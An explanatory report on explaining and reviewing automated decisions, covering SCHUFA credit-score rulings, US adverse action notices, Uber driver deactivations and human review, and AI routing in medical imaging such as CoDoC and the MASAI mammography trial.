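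This presumption will sometimes be wrong. A bank may receive a score but refuse the loan because the applicant is unemployed. SCHUFA would then have to rebut the presumption or write an explanation it did not owe. Under the stricter approach, people whose scores did lead to the refusal could lose the right to an explanation because the bank held the evidence. That error seems worse, so a low bar is reasonable.

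SCHUFA still won all four appeals. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to explain the scores without finding that they had harmed anyone's chances of a contract. The court must now examine that. Its order was also too vague, because it referred to the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to the score's "informative value" without specifying what SCHUFA had to supply. The claimants can reword their requests. Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that, for now, SCHUFA does not have to tell them anything more.

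The condition may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and never sends to businesses. If that is right, no business can have refused a contract because of it, and the GDPR does not require SCHUFA to explain it. Someone who checks her base score before applying for a loan could be entitled to less explanation than someone whose application has already been refused.

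Hubrig objects that the court has turned a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage after a refusal. This is a serious objection, because an explanation given before someone applies can prevent a wrongful refusal rather than only help to reverse it. But the court's reading follows from Article 22, which covers only decisions with significant effects. People can also still ask for the data a bureau holds about them even if they haven't been refused credit, and that data is often enough to find a factual mistake.

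A regional court in Bayreuth had gone further in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), which ordered SCHUFA to tell a woman which stored data it had used for each score and how much weight each item carried. The Federal Court's wording concerns types of data, so less detail may be enough to satisfy it.

Two newer laws may matter more to future applicants. A German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, while SCHUFA was replacing its old model with one based on 12 published criteria. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since the same day. Under the directive, applicants can ask the lender for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision if the credit assessment involved automated processing. They don't have to show that a score was decisive.

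### The American list of reasons

American law requires lenders to explain credit refusals, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not specific enough.

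The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons a lender must give for refusing credit, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One, a simple form of feature attribution, compares the refused applicant with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender finds that group's average points on each factor and reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages.

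A lender's reasons for refusing credit can be very brief. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it doesn't have to explain how that factor affected the applicant's score. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used, the main factors that lowered that score, the name of the bureau and the applicant's right to dispute errors.

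In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender using AI must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. It also said that ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form was not enough if that item did not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular still stands before relying on it. The statute and the regulation require specific reasons whether or not the circulars stand.

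American applicants get a short explanation in many more cases than applicants under the GDPR do, and they learn of their right to it without having to ask. The GDPR entitles an applicant to a fuller explanation, but only if she asks for it and shows that the decision was automated and significant.

### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose the applicant with €9,000 of debt receives one of the following letters. The first names the kinds of data the system looked at:

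> We cannot offer you a loan. An automated check of your payment history, debts and income did not produce the score we require.

The second gives reasons:

> We refused your loan because of the amount of your existing debts and the length of your current employment.

The third describes how the system used her data:

> An automated system refused your loan. It used four facts: debts of €9,000, eight months in your current job, income of €2,100 a month and no missed payments. You scored 535 points, and a loan requires 550. Starting from the average applicant's score of 580, you lost 40 points because your debts are more than a third of your yearly income, a level at which past borrowers fell behind more often. You lost another 15 for your short time in the job and gained 10 for your income. Your payment record made no difference. With debts of €6,000, you would have received the loan. If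 a fact is wrong or missing, you can ask a member of staff to reconsider.

The table shows how the rules would probably treat each letter, assuming its contents are true and the GDPR right applies. For the German judgments, another assumption is that a credit bureau produced the score and wrote the letter.

| Letter | Regulation B | CJEU in C-203/22 | German judgments of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
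| First | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague |
| Second | Accepted as a statement of reasons | Probably too little, because it doesn't show which data the system used or how | Too little, because it gives no criteria or weights |
| Third | Accepted, with more detail than required | Probably accepted | Probably accepted, if it leaves no obvious puzzle unexplained |

A fourth letter containing the complete scoring formula would reveal more than the third but still fail the CJEU's test. A letter between the second and third in detail might satisfy the AI Act's less specific right to an explanation.

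The second letter is less useful than it looks. If the applicant paid off €3,000 last month and her file still shows the old balance, she can't spot the mistake from the phrase "the amount of your existing debts", because she does have debts. She would see it immediately from the figure of €9,000, and would learn from the counterfactual that correcting the balance would change the result.

### What refused people want from an explanation

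Experiments suggest that people value an explanation and a way to challenge the decision for different reasons. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people scenarios about loan decisions with high or low stakes. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. Some participants worried that they would receive more information than they could understand.

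The style of explanation may matter less than its designers hope. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns and colleagues compared several styles, using scenarios that included loans and insurance. The style affected how just people found the decisions mainly when they could compare several styles, but a real applicant normally sees just one.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another was told how the AI worked, and the third was told how it had reached its recommendation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from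 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among those told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers attribute the added trust to a sense that the procedure was fair and, above all, to feeling respected. That is a real benefit, and a court might welcome fewer hopeless appeals. But the experiment didn't test whether participants became better at telling a sound ruling from a mistaken one. If explanations discourage justified appeals as much as hopeless ones, more errors will go uncorrected. A general explanation of the AI lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the particular recommendation, although it gives people much less to base an appeal on. A company that wanted fewer complaints could therefore get most of this effect from a well-written general notice.

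These were imagined decisions, and even the participants who received explanations leaned slightly towards appealing. People with real money at stake may be harder to satisfy. By June 2026, vzbv was reporting complaints about the transparency and clarity of SCHUFA's new score, which the company had presented as easier to understand. These complaints suggest that a published list of criteria doesn't give some people the answer they wanted, but they don't show how common the problem is, because they come only from dissatisfied people.

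*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed several technical explanations to legal experts, who filled in a questionnaire and then gave interviews. The experts found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they helped people exercise their rights. The study could not identify a single method that clearly complied with the GDPR. Whether the experts thought an explanation complied depended closely on whether the person receiving it could act on it.

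### Whether an attribution can reveal a wrong decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the usual technical explanations cannot by themselves support the right to contest a decision. For example, a system might refuse two applicants with identical files, only one of whom would have repaid the loan. A feature attribution is calculated from the model and the file, so both applicants receive the same scores for debt, employment and income, and those scores cannot show which refusal was a mistake. A counterfactual has the same limitation.

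The paper asks lenders to provide four other things:

- the values the system used for each input, so that the applicant can find mistakes in her file
- information about whether equally accurate models would have reached a different result for her, which researchers call predictive multiplicity
- a limited number of chances to run the model with altered inputs
- a way to submit facts that the system did not consider

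The criticism is right about what an attribution contains, but the applicant has information that the model lacks, such as what she owes, where she works and whether an old default was hers. If the attribution lists a default she never had as a reason for the refusal, she has good grounds to object. It can also reveal a factor that the lender should not have used, such as her nationality. In both cases the attribution points to a possible error, which she can prove with her evidence.

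If a refused applicant's file contains a wrong figure, the list of input values would be enough for her to find it, and the attribution mainly helps her see which figures matter. The attribution helps much less when every fact is correct but the model predicts badly for someone like her. She then needs evidence from outside the file, or the knowledge that other good models would have approved her. European courts have not required lenders to provide information about other models. The CJEU's standard does cover the data used. The court also suggested telling applicants how different data would have changed the result, which would give her one or two of the answers she could get by running the model herself.

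Counterfactuals more plausibly help people contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) starts from the argument that knowing which variables produced a decision helps people challenge it, and examines how far counterfactuals do this. In the loan case, "with debts of €6,000 you would have received the loan" is decisive evidence that the refusal was wrong if the applicant really owes €6,000, but gives her no reason to think so if she owes €9,000.

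Another weakness of attributions is that they depend on the lender's choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models based on decision trees with linear models and found systematically different attributions even when the two made identical predictions. This held for every dataset and for both explanation methods tested, SHAP and LIME. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same person and give different principal reasons, each accurately describing its own system. That is compatible with the CJEU's ruling, which requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. But the applicant would be mistaken to read either list of reasons as an account of what makes her a poor risk.

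The calculation can also misdescribe the lender's own model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models for which SHAP scores misrepresent which inputs matter, and warns that these scores can mislead human decision makers. The examples prove that the fault is possible but don't show how often it occurs in real credit models. A lender can guard against it by changing the inputs it named as reasons and checking that the result changes in the way the letter describes.

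*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* concludes that if a lender cannot give people enough support to contest a decision, it is questionable whether the decision should be automated at all. A lender with a poor explanation method can instead show the applicant the data it used and let her put her objections to someone who can overturn the refusal. The Consumer Credit Directive now gives her a right to request that review, but the value of that right depends on how seriously the reviewer examines her request.

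## What counts as human review in Uber's driver deactivations

Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. A company can avoid this ban by having a person review each case first, so courts and regulators have to decide whether that review is real. Courts did so in two Dutch cases about the ride-hailing company Uber, which closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings.

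The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions to the ban: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. A law that permits automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

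Human review before a decision therefore means that Article 22 doesn't apply. Review afterwards is a safeguard for an automated decision that an exception already permits, so offering an appeal doesn't make a decision lawful if no exception covers it.

In joint guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities warn companies against "fabricating human involvement" to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority, builds on those guidelines. A person's signature on the final decision may not be enough if she draws strongly on an automated score, as in the SCHUFA case.

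### How drivers lost their accounts

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. When the software flagged such a case, it temporarily blocked the driver's account, and a blocked driver could not earn anything through Uber. A low rating could also lead to a temporary block, and a rating that stayed low could lead to a permanent one.

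In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the complaints of 171 French drivers to France's data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

The authority found that Uber had used fully automated decisions to block drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes this finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions to comply with Article 13. Uber's privacy notice had once mentioned automated deactivation for fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law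 firm's account of an earlier case, so Uber probably gave drivers too little information rather than none. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has made a final ruling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities.

Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because the decisions affected few drivers, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

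Whether a person decided the permanent deactivations is a question of fact, which Uber could help settle with records of who decided each case and what they looked at. Uber's point about brief suspensions concerns the separate question of whether the effect was significant. Losing a week's income could be significant, though losing one evening's fares may not be. Similarly, draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that freezing a bank account over possible fraud can be a significant automated decision.

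The figure of 126 is relevant because authorities must consider how many people were affected when they set a fine. But it covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, and it leaves out everyone the software suspended over suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published its own count, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

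### The reviewers in Kraków

In the earlier case, Uber did have human reviewers. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that London drivers had brought, with their union's help, against Uber and its competitor Ola. In one, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for fraud. BDK Advokati explains that Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. The two also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the lower-court case.

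The lower court had accepted these reviews as human involvement, but the appeal court overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the appeal court's reasoning. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand, but it did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

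Three of the four drivers won on this point. Uber had interviewed the fourth before closing the account, and the court accepted the interview as plausible evidence of real human involvement.

Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found the reviews to be only symbolic. WageIndicator's account suggests a narrower finding, that Uber failed to prove the reviews were more than symbolic. On that reading, another company whose reviewers are conscientious but leave no record could fail the same test.

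The court held that drivers have a right to an explanation only when a decision is solely automated, so the fourth driver's claim failed because of the interview. It held that the other three should have received an explanation, and it rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

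In the other two rulings, one of them against Ola, the court granted most of the requests for information about matching passengers to drivers, setting fares and scoring the risk of fraud. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber later had to pay that amount for failing to comply with the ruling in the case of two drivers.

The table combines the court case and the fine.

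| Reason | Temporary block | Permanent deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Dutch authority: no human involvement. Uber: usually brief | Appeal court: solely automated for three of four drivers. Uber: a person reviewed each case |
| Low ratings | Dutch authority: no human involvement | Dutch authority: no human involvement. Uber: never automated |

### A test of meaningful involvement

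The court's reasoning and the regulators' guidance suggest a four-part test. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, the information to recognise a wrong one, and enough time to use that information. The company also needs a record of what the reviewer did and whether the outcome changed.

A reviewer can have formal authority to overrule a system but be afraid to use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of Polish job centres, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made to its output. A trainer warned some of them that the ministry would check their changes and expect an explanation. Staff rarely overruled the algorithm. An employer can reduce this pressure by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or reject an output, so that accepting is no longer easier.

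The reviewer may also need facts that the software doesn't have. In another of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. Similarly, an Uber driver may have taken a detour because the police had closed a road. If the reviewer sees only the fraud signal and the route, she will probably reach the same conclusion as the software. The fourth driver's interview was persuasive partly because it gave the driver a chance to supply facts before Uber decided.

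The Dutch authority doesn't set a minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision. But a company can compare the time its reviewers have for each case with the time a proper review takes. A reviewer who handles 210 cases in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each. If it takes ten minutes to read the trip record and the driver's reply, she could properly review only 42 cases a day.

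An average can also hide large differences between cases. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, describes a manager who studies candidates with a "green" score but only glances at those with a "red" one before rejecting them. The regulator considers these rejections solely automated, even though a person clicks the button to reject the candidate. Its draft guidance therefore applies the test to every decision and treats occasional spot checks as insufficient.

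The ICO also advises organisations to record how a person was involved. A useful record of a driver's deactivation would list the evidence the reviewer opened, any contact with the driver, the reason for the decision and whether it differed from the software's proposal. Uber is not the only organisation that lacks such evidence. In a reply to the Dutch authority, the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst) acknowledged the authority's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when the tax office's system selected someone, or that the office could not yet show that it had.

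### Review before or after the decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is stricter than Article 22 for people who work through apps. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. The staff who oversee automated systems must have the authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, which addresses the fear of reprisal in the Polish job centres.

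EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, as Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country does this, so a driver's protection may still depend on where she works. Before the deadline, CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps.

Britain has moved in the other direction. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, confirms in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that all the Act's data protection provisions are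 now in force.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, or that rely on a legal basis called recognised legitimate interests. For other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the company to inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the government set by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

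| Law | Can software alone deactivate a driver? | When does a person review the case? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only under an exception | Beforehand, or on request afterwards if the contract or consent exception applies |
| Platform Work Directive | No | Beforehand, and again if the driver asks |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Usually, with safeguards | On request afterwards |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, according to PPC Land. The change would bring the general EU rule closer to Britain's, but the Platform Work Directive would still protect drivers.

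Review on request is cheaper for the company, but it helps only drivers who ask, and they lose income while they wait. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 100 of them are innocent. Each driver earns €120 a day, each guilty driver costs customers €50 a day, and reviewers never make a mistake.

If a person reviews every case before any suspension and this takes a day, innocent drivers lose nothing, while guilty drivers cost customers €45,000. If the software suspends everyone immediately and a person reviews cases only on request, taking five days, the result depends on how many innocent drivers ask. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention. If 40 of the 100 innocent drivers don't ask, the other 60 lose a total of €36,000 before they can work again, and the 40 stay suspended.

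A third option is to suspend everyone immediately and have a person check every case within a day, without waiting for a request. Innocent drivers would lose €12,000 in total, and customers would lose nothing. On these figures, this option does the least harm, but the directive doesn't allow it, because a person must make the decision to suspend too. Under Article 22, it would need an exception unless a one-day suspension had no significant effect.

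The argument for suspending first is much weaker for low ratings. A poor average builds up over many trips, so waiting another day for a reviewer does customers little harm. Urgency is therefore not a good reason to let software alone permanently deactivate a driver for low ratings. The Dutch authority says Uber did this, and Uber denies it.

### When reviewers rarely change the outcome

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 proposed deactivations and reverse ten. If the software was wrong about only ten drivers, the reviewers may have caught every error. If it was wrong about 100, they missed at least 90. The reversal rate is 1% either way, so it can't show whether the software is accurate or the reviewers are passive.

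According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO similarly warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement is therefore a reason to look for other evidence of whether the review was genuine.

The Dutch authority likewise treats the reversal rate as a starting point, and suggests giving reviewers some misleading data or wrong outputs. Suppose a company plants 50 errors among the real cases, and reviewers also reverse ten real decisions. If they catch 45 of the planted errors, their detection rate is about 90%, and the software made an estimated 11 mistakes in the real cases. If they catch only five, the rate is about 10% and the estimate rises to about 100 mistakes. This assumes that the planted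 errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that the ten reversals were right. The company must also remove the planted cases before they affect any driver.

It can also have reviewers decide some cases without seeing the software's output, then compare their decisions with the software's. When the two differ, someone still has to establish the facts to determine which was right. A high reversal rate needs the same check, because reviewers who distrust the software may reinstate drivers who committed fraud.

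Even a proper review may leave the outcome unchanged. Uber closed the fourth driver's account after the interview, yet the court accepted that a person had probably taken a real part in the decision.

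## How medical images are routed to clinicians

The Uber cases depended on whether a person had really reviewed a decision, not on how often the reviewer was right. In medical imaging, researchers can also measure accuracy, because a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows which patients were ill. They can then compare the software's errors with the clinician's to decide which images each should read.

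### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, engineers train a system to decide which cases to leave to a person, based on where that person tends to err. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the framework in 2018. The framework extends Chow's work on abstention by modelling what happens after the machine abstains.

For an image x, let a(x) be the AI's answer, m the clinician's answer and y the truth. Let s(x) be 1 if the system sends the image to the clinician and 0 if it decides alone. The aim is to minimise

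E[(1 − s(x)) · 1{a(x) ≠ y} + s(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

Here E is the average over all images, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The formula therefore adds the AI's errors on the images it keeps to the clinician's errors on the images she receives. The best policy sends an image to the clinician when

P(m = y | x) ≥ P(a(x) = y | x)

which means that she is at least as likely as the AI to be right about that image. Any cost of review enters as in the threshold rule.

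The table shows an invented set of 1,000 scans for which the AI's confidence matches its accuracy in each group.

| Scans | Number | AI correct | Radiologist correct | Errors if AI decides | Errors if radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 98% | 96% | 12 | 24 |
| Unusual anatomy | 200 | 90% | 97% | 20 | 6 |
| Very faint signs | 200 | 80% | 70% | 40 | 60 |

The AI alone makes 72 errors and the radiologist alone makes 90. A confidence threshold can't send the radiologist a scan without also sending every scan the AI is less confident about. A threshold of 85% sends only the faint scans and results in 92 errors. Raising it to 95% also sends the scans with unusual anatomy and results in 78 errors, which is still more than the AI makes alone. Learning to defer sends only the scans with unusual anatomy, which reduces the errors to 58 and requires half as many reviews as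 the 95% threshold.

To train such a system, engineers need the correct diagnosis and the clinician's own answer for each image. Engineers find it hard to minimise the number of errors directly because that number changes in jumps, so they use a smoother substitute that Mozannar and Sontag derived in 2020. The network has one output for each possible diagnosis and an extra one for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct diagnosis on every image, but raises the "defer" output only on images the clinician got right. The trained system defers to the clinician when the "defer" output is the highest.

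### CoDoC's deferral band

Hospitals often buy diagnostic AI as a finished product that they cannot retrain, so Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, an add-on that leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). The team, mostly from Google and DeepMind, published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023.

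CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 (certainly healthy) and 1 (certainly ill), the clinician's reading, and the diagnosis confirmed by a biopsy or another test. It isn't given the image, so it can't distinguish between two scans with the same score.

The hospital first sets a cutoff above which the AI's score counts as "cancer". It also chooses a weight λ, between 0 and 1, for sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the process catches. The remaining weight goes to specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Suppose a woman's score is above the cutoff. The AI would recall her for more tests, so deferring changes the outcome only if the clinician would clear her. That is a gain if she is healthy and a loss if she has cancer. CoDoC defers when the weighted gain is larger:

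(1 − λ) · P(score, clinician clears | healthy) > λ · P(score, clinician clears | cancer)

The AI would clear a woman who scores below the cutoff, so deferring to the clinician matters only if the clinician would recall her. That recall is a gain if she has cancer and a loss if she is healthy. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes how cases with middling scores usually go to the clinician, while the AI decides those with very low or very high scores.

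CoDoC has to estimate these probabilities from few cancers, as the UK data used to fit it contained only 243 among 12,169 cases. With so few, many bands can fit the past data equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores before choosing a band. Smoothing made almost no difference on the large datasets, but on a small American dataset it gave better results on new cases than a direct search for the best thresholds.

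The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for some of the tests.

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Chest X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Chest X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

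The UK test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity looks low partly because this long follow-up includes cancers that may not have been visible at screening. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. CoDoC cut the number of readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman while catching about as many cancers. The paper's headline figure is 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a cut of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women.

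In the American test, the AI was much worse than the radiologists on both measures, yet the combination had fewer false positives than the radiologists alone. An AI that is worse overall can still be reliable at some scores. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the equal sensitivity of 96.7% means that the radiologists alone and the combination each missed one cancer.

The chest X-rays came from tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, where radiologists and five commercial AI systems had judged who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It produced no clear gain for the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists.

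To test whether a better rule could have helped those two AIs, the team let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral bands and fitted it directly to the test data. This isn't a valid way to measure performance, but it gives an upper limit for any rule based on the AI's score alone. The limit was barely above what each AI achieved by itself. The radiologists may still have been right about some of the AI's errors, but the score did not show which ones.

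In women over 70, the AI's specificity was significantly worse than the radiologist's. CoDoC sent more of these women's cases to the radiologist, although it had no access to their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the combination still did not beat the radiologist.

All of these results come from historical records, in which clinicians read the images unsorted as part of their ordinary work. A radiologist who receives only the doubtful images may read them differently, and a simulation based on her past readings cannot show that.

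### How MASAI assigned radiologists

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested routing on new patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI-supported group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, but it never decided a case alone.

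In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that an AI system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score.

| Risk score | Share of scans | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | None |
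| 8–9 | About 20% | One | Shown after an unaided reading |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | Shown after an unaided reading |

The readers could see the risk score from the start. They first read the scan without marks and then switched on any marks, each with its own score from 1 to 98. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of all scans, all of which scored 10, and the readers had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false positive. A radiologist who was unsure about a scan, whatever its AI score, could refer it to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. If the software failed to process a scan, as happened for 342 women, the scan went through standard reading.

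This routing reserves the second reading for the scans where it is most likely to help, because it can help only if the woman has a cancer that the first reader might miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If a tenth of all scans score 10, these cancers are about 60 times as common among them as among the rest. But only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them, had scored 10, so more than half would have gone to a single reader.

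### What MASAI found

The full results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection did not come from more false alarms.

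The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a 12% difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial required evidence that any increase was below 20%, and the result narrowly met that requirement. This supports the claim that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

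The two results are closely connected, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The interval rates correspond to about 82 and 93 further cancers, respectively. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest came from fewer interval cancers.

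Some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble, and finding those would raise sensitivity while exposing women to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group, which is some evidence against this worry, but long-term follow-up would be needed to settle it.

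In the interim results, based on the first 80,000 women, the number of readings fell 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. The reduction for the whole trial was almost the same, at 44.2%. Most of this follows from the design, because giving 90% of women one reading and 10% two would take 45% fewer readings than giving everyone two. The trial counted readings rather than minutes, so the saving in time could be larger or smaller.

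The MASAI trial is strong evidence that this whole procedure, in a clinic like this one, can find more cancers with far fewer readings. It tested routing and AI support together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the marks. Radiologists in the AI group also saw risk scores and were instructed to recall the riskiest 1%, and any of these could have led them to find more cancers. A trial could separate the effects of routing and marks by assigning women to four groups: routing alone, marks alone, both or neither.

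MASAI's results may also depend on its staff. Sixteen radiologists at one unit did all the reading, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A clinic that dropped the second reader but let beginners read alone would not be following the tested procedure.

### Germany's PRAIM study

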